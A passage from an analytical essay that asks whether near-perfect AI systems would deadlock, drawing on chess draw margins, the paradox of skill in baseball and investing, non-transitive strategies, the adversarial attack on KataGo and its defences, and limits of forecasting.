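With the earlier invented values of m = 1, μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the head start has to be about 2.5. If both players become twice as accurate, μ and σ halve and a head start of 1.7 is enough. If they become ten times as accurate, 1.15 is enough. With perfect play, only the draw margin m remains, so a player wins every game with a head start above 1 and none with one below it. In a game without draws, such as Hex, m is zero, so any advantage is decisive under perfect play.

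TCEC's openings support this. The strongest engines win about half the time with an advantage of roughly a pawn, while top grandmasters lose blitz matches to Leela even when they start with an extra rook. The Go commenter who expected handicaps to shrink towards zero was describing the number of stones needed to even a game between players of different skill. As that number falls, any stones beyond it become more decisive.

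### Skill and resources

A player can lead in skill, by making better decisions with the same means, or in resources, by having more to work with, such as extra pieces, more time or a better position. If two rivals reach the same ceiling of skill, the skill lead disappears but any resource lead remains, and in many games it then decides the result. The argument from chess engines, that decisive victories end when skill leads do, therefore holds only if the two sides also start roughly level.

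Resources that only improve decisions are an exception. One correspondence chess finalist apparently gained nothing from extra computing power, whereas an extra rook helps because it acts on the board directly. Similarly, two AI systems that had both reached the ceiling of planning ability would gain little from using more computing power to plan a battle, but one could still win by having more weapons. How far numbers make up for quality in war is a separate question, but the two sides would no longer differ in the quality of their planning.

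Stalemate is still a reasonable forecast for conflicts where, as in chess, the sides start nearly balanced and holding out is much easier than winning. A small lead in resources is then not enough to win. Anyone who predicts a stalemate between AI systems has to show that the particular conflict meets both conditions, and the systems' skill is not evidence either way.

Solved games can't show how a real conflict would end, either. Both theorems apply only to games between two players with directly opposed interests. With three rivals, or two rivals who could both be ruined, perfect play may not lead to a single value.

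Resources can also come from an earlier lead in skill. A chess player who wins a rook while the opponent is still making mistakes keeps that advantage, even if the opponent plays perfectly from then on.

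## How narrowing skill gaps leave results to luck

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, but in most other contests part of the result depends on things no competitor controls, such as the weather or a customer's mood. When competitors become more alike in skill and luck stays as large as before, luck decides more of the results, even though everyone is performing better. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin popularised the name "paradox of skill" for this. Luck usually still produces a winner in these contests, whereas closely matched chess engines tend to draw.

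### The disappearance of the .400 hitter

Mauboussin took the idea from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wanted to know why baseball players no longer hit .400. A batting average is the share of a batter's official attempts that end in a hit, so .400 means four hits in ten. A table in *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005) lists 35 season averages of .400 or better from 1876 onwards. Nobody in the American or National League has managed one since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. Yet hitting in general hardly changed. The league average was .259 both between 1876 and 1890, when batters reached .400 12 times, and in the 1980s, when none did.

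In *Losing the Edge*, Gould argued that the whole range of batting averages had narrowed and that the best hitters had not declined. If so, the worst hitters should also have moved towards the average. To check, he compared the five highest and five lowest averages among regular players with the league average for each year. The five best were 91 points above average in the nineteenth century, 81 from 1901 to 1930, and 69 in the five decades after that. The five worst began 71 points below average, and that gap shrank to the mid-30s. It returned to the 40s only in the 1970s, after the leagues had added teams and given jobs to weaker players.

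Some of the early narrowing came from longer seasons. Teams in the 1870s played only 65 to 85 games a season, and Gould notes that averages vary more when players have fewer attempts. If a batter has a 26% chance of a hit each time, luck alone gives his season's average a standard deviation of about 28 points over 250 attempts and 20 points over 500. But schedules had reached 130 to 150 games by the 1890s, so longer seasons can't explain much of the later narrowing.

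Gould thought exceptional hitters had once benefited from disorganised opponents. Fielders did not yet know where to stand, and nobody kept detailed records of each hitter's weaknesses. Miceli emphasises recruitment more. Clubs got better at rejecting weak players, which raised the standard that every hitter faced. In his model, a batting average depends on a player's ability divided by the average ability in the league, so the best hitter's average falls as the league improves, even if he is as good as before.

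In his later book *Full House*, Gould also described a "right wall", the upper limit of human performance. The best players are already near it, so the average player catches up. A capability ceiling like this can make competitors converge, but Miceli's explanation doesn't need one, because he holds the ability of the best players fixed and only removes the worst players. Rivals can therefore become nearly equal while still far from any limit.

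Rivals may also stop converging in skill before they are equal. Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age* reports that Gould's measure of variation fell quickly in the early years of the game but began to stabilise after 1940. A gap between good and average hitters remains. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012), a review of Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation*, Williams's .406 was four standard deviations above average, and a hitter equally far ahead in 2011 would have hit .380.

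### Adding skill and luck

Mauboussin pictures two jars of numbered cards, as Hedge Fund Alpha explains. A competitor draws one card for skill and one for luck, and the result is their sum. If the two draws are unrelated,

Var(results) = Var(skill) + Var(luck)

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. Connerly (2024), in *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory*, uses this formula to compare the role of luck in different sports.

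Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 10 and luck has a standard deviation of 5. The variance of results is 100 + 25 = 125, and luck accounts for 20% of it. If the standard deviation of skill falls to 3 while luck stays the same, the variance is 9 + 25 = 34, and luck accounts for 74% of it. If the same competitors meet 25 times and average their results, good and bad luck partly cancel. The standard deviation of luck falls by a factor of five, the square root of 25, from 5 to 1. The total variance is then 9 + 1 = 10, and luck accounts for 10% of it.

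The last column of the table gives the chance that the better of two competitors comes out ahead, assuming that their skills differ by one standard deviation of skill and that luck follows a bell curve.

| Case | Spread of skill | Spread of luck | Luck's share of variance | Better competitor wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide skill gaps, one contest | 10 | 5 | 20% | 92% |
| Narrow skill gaps, one contest | 3 | 5 | 74% | 66% |
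| Narrow skill gaps, average of 25 contests | 3 | 1 | 10% | 98% |

As skill gaps narrow, luck affects a single contest as much as before, but it accounts for a larger share of the variation in results. Results also bunch together, and their standard deviation falls from 11.2 to 5.8.

Improving skill makes luck more important only if skill also becomes more even. If every competitor's skill rose by 50, the spread of skill would still be 10 and luck would still account for 20% of the variance. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mauboussin defined the paradox by saying that luck becomes more important as skill improves. Taken literally, that is wrong, and his own explanation of Gould's work relies on skill becoming more even. Steady improvement by all AI systems would not by itself leave their contests to chance.

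### Fund managers

Investing looks like a good place to find the paradox. Before costs, one manager can beat the market only if another investor lags behind it. In *Myth Busting, Popular Delusions, and the Variant Perception*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2020) conjecture that the investors who switched to index funds, which track the market, were on average the less skilled ones. The remaining managers would then face stronger opposition, like poker players whose weaker opponents have left the game.

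The returns of competing funds have become more alike. *Why Alpha's Getting More Elusive* (Swedroe) shows that US large-company funds' returns came to vary less around the market's over five decades. Narrowing skill gaps may explain this, but a CFA Institute commentary (2020) points out that managers may also be increasingly copying the index while still charging for their own judgment. Its author suspects that both are happening.

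The share of managers who beat the market by more than their costs has also fallen. *Alpha and the Paradox of Skill* summarises a study by Sebastian and Attaluri that put the share at about 10% in 1989, about 20% in 1993 and 1.6% by 2011. Growth in the industry, rather than a narrowing skill gap, could explain this fall. *Scale and Skill in Active Management* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2014) found that a fund's ability to beat the market declines as the whole industry grows. More money going into the same bargains could have this effect even if some managers were still much better than others.

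If skill differences matter, the same funds should keep winning. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, found that past winners did tend to keep doing well, but that common characteristics of the shares they held, together with their expenses, explained almost all of this persistence. Choi and Zhao, in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced his results for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, as the paradox predicts. However, they attribute the change partly to lower returns on the kinds of shares that past winners had favoured, so some of the earlier persistence was probably not due to skill.

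The newest figures come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which sells indices that compete with active managers and so has a commercial interest in the results. Its reports count how many funds stay in the top half of their category year after year. If results were independent coin tosses, 25% of top-half funds would stay there for the next two years, and 6.25% for the next four.

| Funds | Years | Stayed in the top half | Expected by chance |
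|---|---|---|---|
| US large-company funds | 2023–25 | 49% | 25% |
| US large-company funds | 2021–25 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| All US domestic equity funds | 2021–25 | 7.9% | 6.25% |
| European equity funds | 2021–25 | 16% | 6.25% |

The first three rows come from *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, May 2026), and the last from *Europe Persistence Scorecard* (Tim Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith). *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* treats the 4.5% as evidence that success tends to come from luck. But the figure is that low mostly because of one year, 2023. Of the 334 large-company funds in the top half in 2021, 196 were still there in 2022 and only 23 in 2023. Chance alone would have left about 84 of the 334 by then. Of those 23, 15 stayed in the top half for both of the next two years, when chance would have left about six.

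Independent luck doesn't produce such sharp reversals. The pattern is even clearer among small-company funds. Of those in the top quarter for 2016 to 2020, 58% were in the bottom quarter for the next five years, and under 3% stayed in the top quarter. A likely explanation is that many funds make similar bets, so they win or lose together when the market changes direction. The coin-toss comparison doesn't account for this, so a figure just above or below 6.25% is weak evidence about skill.

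Over longer periods, a fund's past performance is still a poor guide to its future performance. Of all US funds in the top half for 2016 to 2020, 30% were in the top half again for 2021 to 2025, 34% were in the bottom half, and the rest had merged, closed or changed style. These results fit the paradox of skill, but they are weaker evidence for it than baseball results, because indexing, industry growth and shared bets could produce much the same pattern. Some financial markets, such as high-speed trading, do have persistent winners.

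### Three conditions

The paradox applies only if skills converge. Valuentum's *The Skill Paradox Myth* criticises Mauboussin's idea but credits him with noting an exception in professional basketball, where the spread of results has grown as skill has improved. He attributes this to the wide variation in skill among very tall players. In baseball, Miceli points out that adding teams lets in weaker players and that steroids can raise the limit for the best, both of which widen the range of skill again. A skill gap may also reopen among AI developers if one makes a breakthrough that its rivals can't copy, and luck will then matter less.

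Chance must also stay as large as before. If the spread of luck in the earlier example had fallen from 5 to 1.5 while the spread of skill fell from 10 to 3, luck's share would still be 20%, and the better competitor would win just as often. Luck plays little part in marathon running. Between the 1932 and 2008 Olympics, the gap between the winner and the runner in 20th place fell from 40 minutes to nine, but the narrower gap need not have made the winner much harder to predict.

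In the earlier model of chess, all the variation comes from the players' own errors. Without a draw margin, a player with an average advantage of 0.2 and a spread of 1 wins 58% of games, and still wins 58% if greater accuracy halves both numbers. With a draw margin, many of those wins become draws. If the variation instead came from outside the players and stayed at 1 while the advantage halved, the better player would win only 54% of games without a draw margin. Greater accuracy can therefore lead to more draws, results closer to a coin toss, or no change.

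What counts as luck can also change, because it depends partly on what competitors can predict. Someone who can forecast next week's weather no longer has to treat it as luck. Better AI systems might therefore let skill decide some outcomes that luck decides today, to the extent that those outcomes can be predicted.

Finally, luck cancels over a long series only if a win doesn't make the next one more likely. Otherwise, an early accident carries forward. In *Luck in business* (Wagner, 2013), Mauboussin says that when simulated companies launch identical products at the same time, the winner changes from run to run. Buyers copy other buyers, so a little early luck can make one company enormous and ruin another. Edwards and colleagues suspect something similar among European funds. Shares that had done well kept doing well during those years, which may have helped the managers who already owned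 them win again.

A lottery shows how large the effect can be. Two equally skilled rivals each start with one ticket, and a ticket picked at random decides each contest. If no tickets are added, one rival or the other wins at least 20 of 25 contests in only 0.4% of series. If each winner gets another ticket, that happens in 46% of series. An observer would probably mistake the dominant rival for the more skilled one. Repeated contests reveal skill only when each starts afresh, as chess games do.

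### One contest or many

A tennis match between nearly equal players often takes five sets, but it still produces a winner. MoneySense's *Is beating the market harder than ever?* uses Novak Djokovic as an example. He would almost always beat the 200th-best player in the world, but his matches against the second- or third-best often came down to a shot that landed just inside the line.

A long match also contains many points, so Mauboussin regards its result as a fairly reliable sign of who played better. But the number of contests needed to show who is better rises steeply as the skill gap narrows. With luck at 5 and a skill gap of 3, the better competitor has a 95% chance of being ahead after about 15 contests. With a gap of 1, that takes about 135. Companies that compete for thousands of small orders will usually discover which is better, but two countries that fight one decisive war may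 not, because the weaker side wins a single contest about a third of the time even with a gap of 3.

The weaker side can try to improve those odds. Mauboussin advises underdogs to complicate the game and favourites to simplify it, and gives guerrilla warfare as an example. If an underdog in the same contest could increase the spread of luck from 5 to 10, its chance of winning would rise from 34% to 42%. It would also do better in a single contest than in a long series.

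If AI systems were nearly equal in such a contest, the winner would be hard to predict. If the prize is control of a market or a territory, the winner gets all of it however narrow the margin, and the loser may never get a second chance. Two evenly matched rivals might both refuse to take that risk, and their standoff would look like a stalemate. But they would be holding back because each feared losing, not because neither could win, and the standoff could end as soon as one of them decided the odds were good enough.

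## Cycles and exploitable weaknesses among strong players

A rating describes a player's skill with a single number, but a style that beats one opponent can fail against another. Non-transitivity means that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose three players form such a cycle, each beating the next in 70% of games, with no draws. If they all play each other equally often, each wins 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, or 50% overall. Their Elo ratings are therefore equal, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing. All three predictions are wrong, because one player in each pairing scores 70%, which normally corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. More games don't correct the error, because the ratings already match each player's overall score.

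A player in a cycle has a weakness that a prepared opponent can use. Its size is the player's exploitability, the measure that Bowling and colleagues applied to the poker program Cepheus. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives the usual definition:

exploitability = the best score any opponent can get against a strategy − that opponent's game value

In the example, the game value is an average score of 50%. Anyone who expects to face A can copy C's style and score 70%, so A's exploitability is at least 20 percentage points. A could protect itself by choosing at random among the three styles before each game, because each style would then average 50% against it.

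A perfect strategy has zero exploitability but, like Takizawa's Othello program, may fail to punish an opponent's mistakes. Conversely, a program can do well in tests and still be easy to beat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but have serious flaws of their own.

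Two players can have even results against each other and still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock will draw every game, but each would lose every game to someone who always chose paper.

Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so an exact calculation like the one for Cepheus is impossible. Researchers instead train an attacker against a particular program and see how often it wins. That win rate is only a minimum estimate of the program's weakness, because a better attacker might win more often.

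### The spinning-top hypothesis

If cycles disappeared as players improved, ratings would become more trustworthy at the top. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that cycles at least shrink in the games people enjoy. Such games reward practice, so there is a clear direction of improvement, but they also offer many styles of similar overall strength that do well against some rivals and badly against others. Czarnecki and colleagues expect this variety to matter less as players get stronger, and to be small among the very worst strategies too. Plotted with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width, the game looks like a spinning top.

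"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players spend the first part of the game placing stones on their own halves of the board as a code that tells the opponent which strategy each is using. They then look up the pair of strategies in an agreed table and play to win or to lose as it directs. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. These strategies are weak, and nobody would seriously play this way, so the proof shows that enormous cycles exist but not that they become rare near the top level of play.

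For that, Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments with eight small board games. For each game, they created about 1,000 programs that differed in how far ahead they searched and how they made random choices. Some of the programs tried to lose. The researchers collected results for every pairing, then found the mixture of programs that no program in the set could beat on average. The programs in that mixture formed the first cluster. They removed those programs and repeated the process with the rest until none were left. A program that beats all the others forms a cluster alone. Programs that beat one another in a cycle tend to end up in the same cluster, so large clusters are a sign of non-transitivity.

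The clusters were largest at medium strength in all eight games: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. The ninth test, which used about 900 StarCraft II agents from AlphaStar's training, showed a similar pattern. The experiments did not include chess or full-sized Go. Even in 3×3 Go, some of the strongest clusters contained more than one program.

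The pattern did not hold in Blotto, where both players secretly divide units among several fields and try to outnumber the opponent on as many as possible. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so a good player has to be unpredictable. The clusters kept growing as players got stronger, because better play required mixing more and more divisions. A very simple form of poker gave a similar result.

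Czarnecki and colleagues point out that researchers invented games like Blotto to study theory, while people play the other games for enjoyment. Real conflicts don't have to be enjoyable, and rivals often commit money or people before they know what the other side has done, which resembles Blotto more than Connect Four. In such conflicts, cycles may well persist among the best players, although these experiments can't establish that.

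### Different players, different patterns

*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) compared many of the same games by mapping which strategies beat which. Hex, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four again looked alike, but the AlphaStar agents fell into a different group. Among those agents, the number of cyclical relationships was strongly correlated with strength. A strong correlation over the whole range is surprising, because in a spinning top cycling rises and then falls as strength increases.

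AlphaStar's training may explain the difference. Its developers trained new agents to beat all the earlier ones, so the first agents lost to nearly all later ones. Cycles emerged later, when the developers added "exploiters", agents that specialise in finding other agents' weaknesses. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that these results describe AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft.

Omidshafiei and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in Go. Seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, formed a ranking with no cycles, while a varied sample of programs playing on a 3×3 board was strongly cyclical. Board size may explain part of the difference, but the choice of players also contributes. AlphaGo's developers built all seven versions to play well, not to exploit one another. Top engines can appear to form a neat ranking for the same reason.

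The evidence from human games mostly agrees with the spinning top. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion games from two chess websites and found that cycling was most common at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700, where most players are, and less common above and below that range. They suggest that players get stuck there because a new approach that beats some opponents loses to others. However, even the best players in such data are much weaker than engines.

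In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Their method could exaggerate the narrowing at the top. Where they had no games between two rating groups, they used the result predicted by Elo ratings, and these predictions cannot form a cycle. If games were scarcest among the very best and worst players, as seems likely, the method would have found fewer cycles there even if cycles were just as common.

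Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a Xiangqi program that learned by playing against itself. The winning rates were 62%, 54% and 63%, from at least 100 games per pairing. Over 100 games without draws between equal players, the winning rate has a standard deviation of five percentage points. The 54% could therefore easily be due to chance, so the results suggest a cycle but don't establish one.

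The program JiangJun trains against a changing mixture of its earlier versions to keep it from forgetting how to beat one as it improves against another. An attacker trained to exploit JiangJun won 8.41% of games, while one trained to exploit the standard self-taught program won 25.53%. Both figures are rough estimates of how exploitable the programs are, because neither attacker was perfect.

### The attack on KataGo

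Researchers found a much larger weakness in Go in 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's moves as training data. To plan ahead, the attacker used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

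The first attacker beat KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass and trained another attacker.

The second attacker exploited a more serious flaw. When KataGo's stones form a large ring, it often misjudges their safety and fails to save them in time. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move.

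Yet most amateurs can beat this attacker. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the cycle spans almost the whole range of human skill. Human experts also learned the attacker's method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The result could also fit the spinning top, which narrows near perfect play, because KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against people suggest. Over equal numbers of games with each colour, a perfect player would score at least 50% against anyone, but KataGo scored less than 3%. The earlier experiments could easily have missed this kind of cycle, because their board-game programs varied in search and randomness, and nobody had trained them to beat one particular opponent.

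### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from such positions, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether this defence and two others could withstand new attackers.

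In one of these, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The transformer program reached the level of top human players.

The table gives results for the ring attack and its variants. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. A search step is roughly one continuation the defending program examines before it moves.

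| Defending program | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed to stop newly trained attackers, though some made the attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defence, won 42% of games. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 steps per move and 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

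Tseng and colleagues found another kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 search steps, but it became less effective as KataGo searched more.

Defending against any fixed attack was easy, but small changes to the ring, which make little difference to a person, defeated KataGo again. The transformer failed too, so KataGo's original network design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never learn that those habits are dangerous.

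Training against a wider variety of opponents should then help, and later experiments in other games suggest that it does to some extent. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs trained against a population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a dedicated attacker still learned to win more than half its games against each of them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that in a small three-player version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, attackers gained about 1.0 units per round against an early version of a self-taught program and about 0.25 against later ones that had trained more.

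Finding weaknesses is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for situations in which a game-playing program makes mistakes, without first training an attacker. Such a method can help developers repair their own systems or help rivals prepare an attack.

### Chess positions that Stockfish misjudges

Chess engines can also misjudge fortresses, which are defensive positions that the opponent can't break into, even with a large advantage in material. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to make progress, while Black can move the king back and forth forever. A person can quickly see that the position is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until the 50-move rule comes within reach of its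 search.

Similar positions sometimes occur in games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which a version of Leela built a fortress from a lost position. Stockfish estimated its advantage at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its estimate stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. This game shows that at least one version of Leela can do better than Stockfish on fortresses, contrary to the forum post's claim.

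*Diversifying AI* (2023) includes fortresses in a set of chess puzzles that are hard for engines, alongside unusual sacrifices and long plans to prevent an opponent's ideas. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares an engine's evaluations of logically equivalent positions. Leela sometimes evaluated two such positions differently, so at least one of the two evaluations had to be wrong.

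These errors don't seem to hurt Stockfish's results much. A commenter replying to the forum post explains that fortresses are rare and that every change to Stockfish has to pass test games against another version of the engine. Detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks that someone could easily fix the problem if they accepted a slightly weaker engine overall.

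That is a good explanation of why Stockfish keeps winning, but it relies on test games in which both sides have nearly the same blind spot, so neither is likely to aim for a fortress. The games therefore measure how often the weakness matters by accident. An opponent who steered towards fortresses might benefit from it more.

Even then, the opponent would usually gain only a draw. If Stockfish evaluates a drawn position as won, it may drop half a point, but the draw margin means it need not lose, whereas KataGo's mistake loses the game.

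Finalists in correspondence chess have months to look for positions that their opponents' engines misjudge, but in the 33rd world championship final none of them won a game on the board. Any weakness that could make a top engine lose from a normal starting position must therefore be hard to reach against a careful player. But these players can compare engines and overrule them, so their results don't show how Stockfish would do alone against an attacker trained to beat it.

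### What an even score leaves open

Two copies of KataGo would score about evenly over a long match, yet both would lose almost every game to an attacking program that amateurs can beat. So when two AI systems keep scoring evenly against each other, they may be close to perfect play, or they may share an undiscovered weakness. Finding out which requires trying hard to exploit each system. If they do share a weakness, the stalemate would last only until one side found it.

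The attack on KataGo depended on the attacker being able to play as many practice games as it needed against a copy that never changed. A company or army could make this much harder by keeping its system secret or updating it often. But the ring attack also worked to some extent against Go programs that the attacker had never practised on. Tseng and colleagues found that it beat their transformer in 2.5% of games before any retraining. If rivals build their systems in similar ways, one might find a weakness in another's system by attacking its own.

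None of these experiments made a game larger while keeping the training method the same, so they don't show whether a larger space of strategies contains more weaknesses. It might, because training can cover only a tiny part of such a space, and a program that learns from itself mostly sees positions that its own style leads to. Tseng and colleagues reasonably expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in real-world applications than in Go, where the rules are fixed and an attacker has a limited choice of moves.

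Size is unlikely to be the only factor. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also misjudged ring positions on an 11×11 board, so shrinking the game did not remove the flaw. They also point to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10^175 times larger than Go's. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, uses a training method that aims for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Nobody can calculate how close it comes, but it suggests that the training method may matter as much as the size of the game. A larger game could also contain more weaknesses but make each one harder to find, because attackers have more to search.

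How quickly a system can learn from a defeat also matters. Once someone explains the ring attack to novice Go players, they can defend against it and against variations that KataGo needed more training to handle. A system that learned as easily might lose only a few games to a newly discovered attack. Those losses would matter little unless the first one decided the conflict.

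## Whether open-ended domains have ceilings

The argument from chess engines applies to trading, war and science only if they have capability ceilings, as chess does. These domains are open-ended, meaning that people can keep adding new moves, tools and goals. Nobody can prove that they have a ceiling by working backwards from the final positions, as researchers did for checkers, because there is no complete list of positions. People still claim that such ceilings exist, and some of these claims can be checked.

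### Four kinds of limit

A system can stop improving at a task for several different reasons.

- A physical limit comes from the laws of nature. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the best circuits use transistors only ten times as wide as a typical atom, so they can't keep shrinking for long.
- An information limit applies when the facts that would settle a question are missing. Nobody can reliably call a fair coin toss in advance.
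- A computation limit applies when the facts are all there but working out the answer takes too long. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, but no computer can search them all.
- A test limit belongs to the measurement. A student who answers every exam question correctly scores 100%, and so does a much better student. Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it reveals nothing about the gap between the two students.

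Only physical limits are the same for every rival. An information limit depends on what each rival knows, and a computation limit rises when someone buys more computers or finds a better algorithm. So even if two AI systems have stopped improving, they may have stopped at different levels.

### New tasks

A ceiling on one task also doesn't limit the tasks people can invent. Wind and hull design limit the speed of a sailing ship, so two shipyards that had reached that limit would build equally fast sailing ships. A shipyard could then take the lead by building a good steamship.

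Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what it means for a system to keep producing new things. The system makes a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, number T, with an average error of E[ℓ(t,T)]. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

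- Novelty: however far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict comes later. For every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].
- Learnability: seeing more of the sequence makes the rest easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and unsurprising to an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace.

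Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a while. AdA, an AI agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion simulated tasks, stopped showing much novelty after about a month of training. It plateaued because of its training setup, in which the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was too small. Larger networks and more tasks both raised the plateau.

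AlphaGo, another of their examples, kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But Go has a finite number of strategies, so better ones must eventually run out. A domain can therefore produce a long run of surprises and still have a ceiling. The definition also measures surprise rather than power, so a system that endlessly produced original music could satisfy it without gaining an advantage over anyone.

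Under this definition, premise 3 of the chess argument holds only if rivals reach the ceiling on every existing task that matters in a conflict and also run out of useful new ones.

### The limit of information

Forecasting is a good place to study information limits because they can be calculated. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, then

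expected score = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error, while the first remains even when the forecast is exactly right. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 gets 0.22 on average, so forecasting 0.7 would improve the score by only 0.01.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect. The better forecaster would need about 230 questions on unrelated events like this one to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The difference can still be worth money. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and the market prices it at 60 cents, a buyer who knows the true probability is 0.7 makes an average profit of 10 cents, or 17%.

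But *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) questions an assumption behind "true probability", arguing that claims about what is predictable depend entirely on the information a forecaster has. It separates error caused by missing knowledge, which people could in principle remove, from randomness that nobody could ever model.

Suppose that 0.7 is the right probability based on everything in the newspapers. One forecaster then pays for a private poll, which is equally likely to move the probability up to 0.95 or down to 0.45. The poll lowers the best expected score from 0.21 to 0.1475, an improvement roughly six times as large as that from correcting the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7. Two AI systems with perfect judgement would forecast equally well from the same newspapers, but if one could also commission polls, launch satellites or read the other's messages, it would forecast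 better.

An opponent can also create an information limit on purpose. If a rival chooses at random among three equally likely plans, no forecaster can pick the right one more than a third of the time, unless the forecaster finds out after the rival has chosen.

### Weather beyond two weeks

The best-known information limit is in weather forecasting. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless, and meteorologists have long thought this happens after about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

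How firm the limit is depends on how errors grow. If they double in a fixed time d, making the initial errors k times smaller extends the forecast by d × log₂k. With a doubling time of one day, measurements ten times as accurate would add 3.3 days to the forecast, and another tenfold improvement would add 3.3 more. Each extension requires much more accurate measurements, but the forecast can be extended indefinitely.

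The two-week limit is supposed to be firmer because errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement therefore extends forecasts by less than the one before, and their range never passes a fixed number of days. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the initial errors of current forecasts to a tenth would extend the forecasts to only about 15 days in the middle latitudes.

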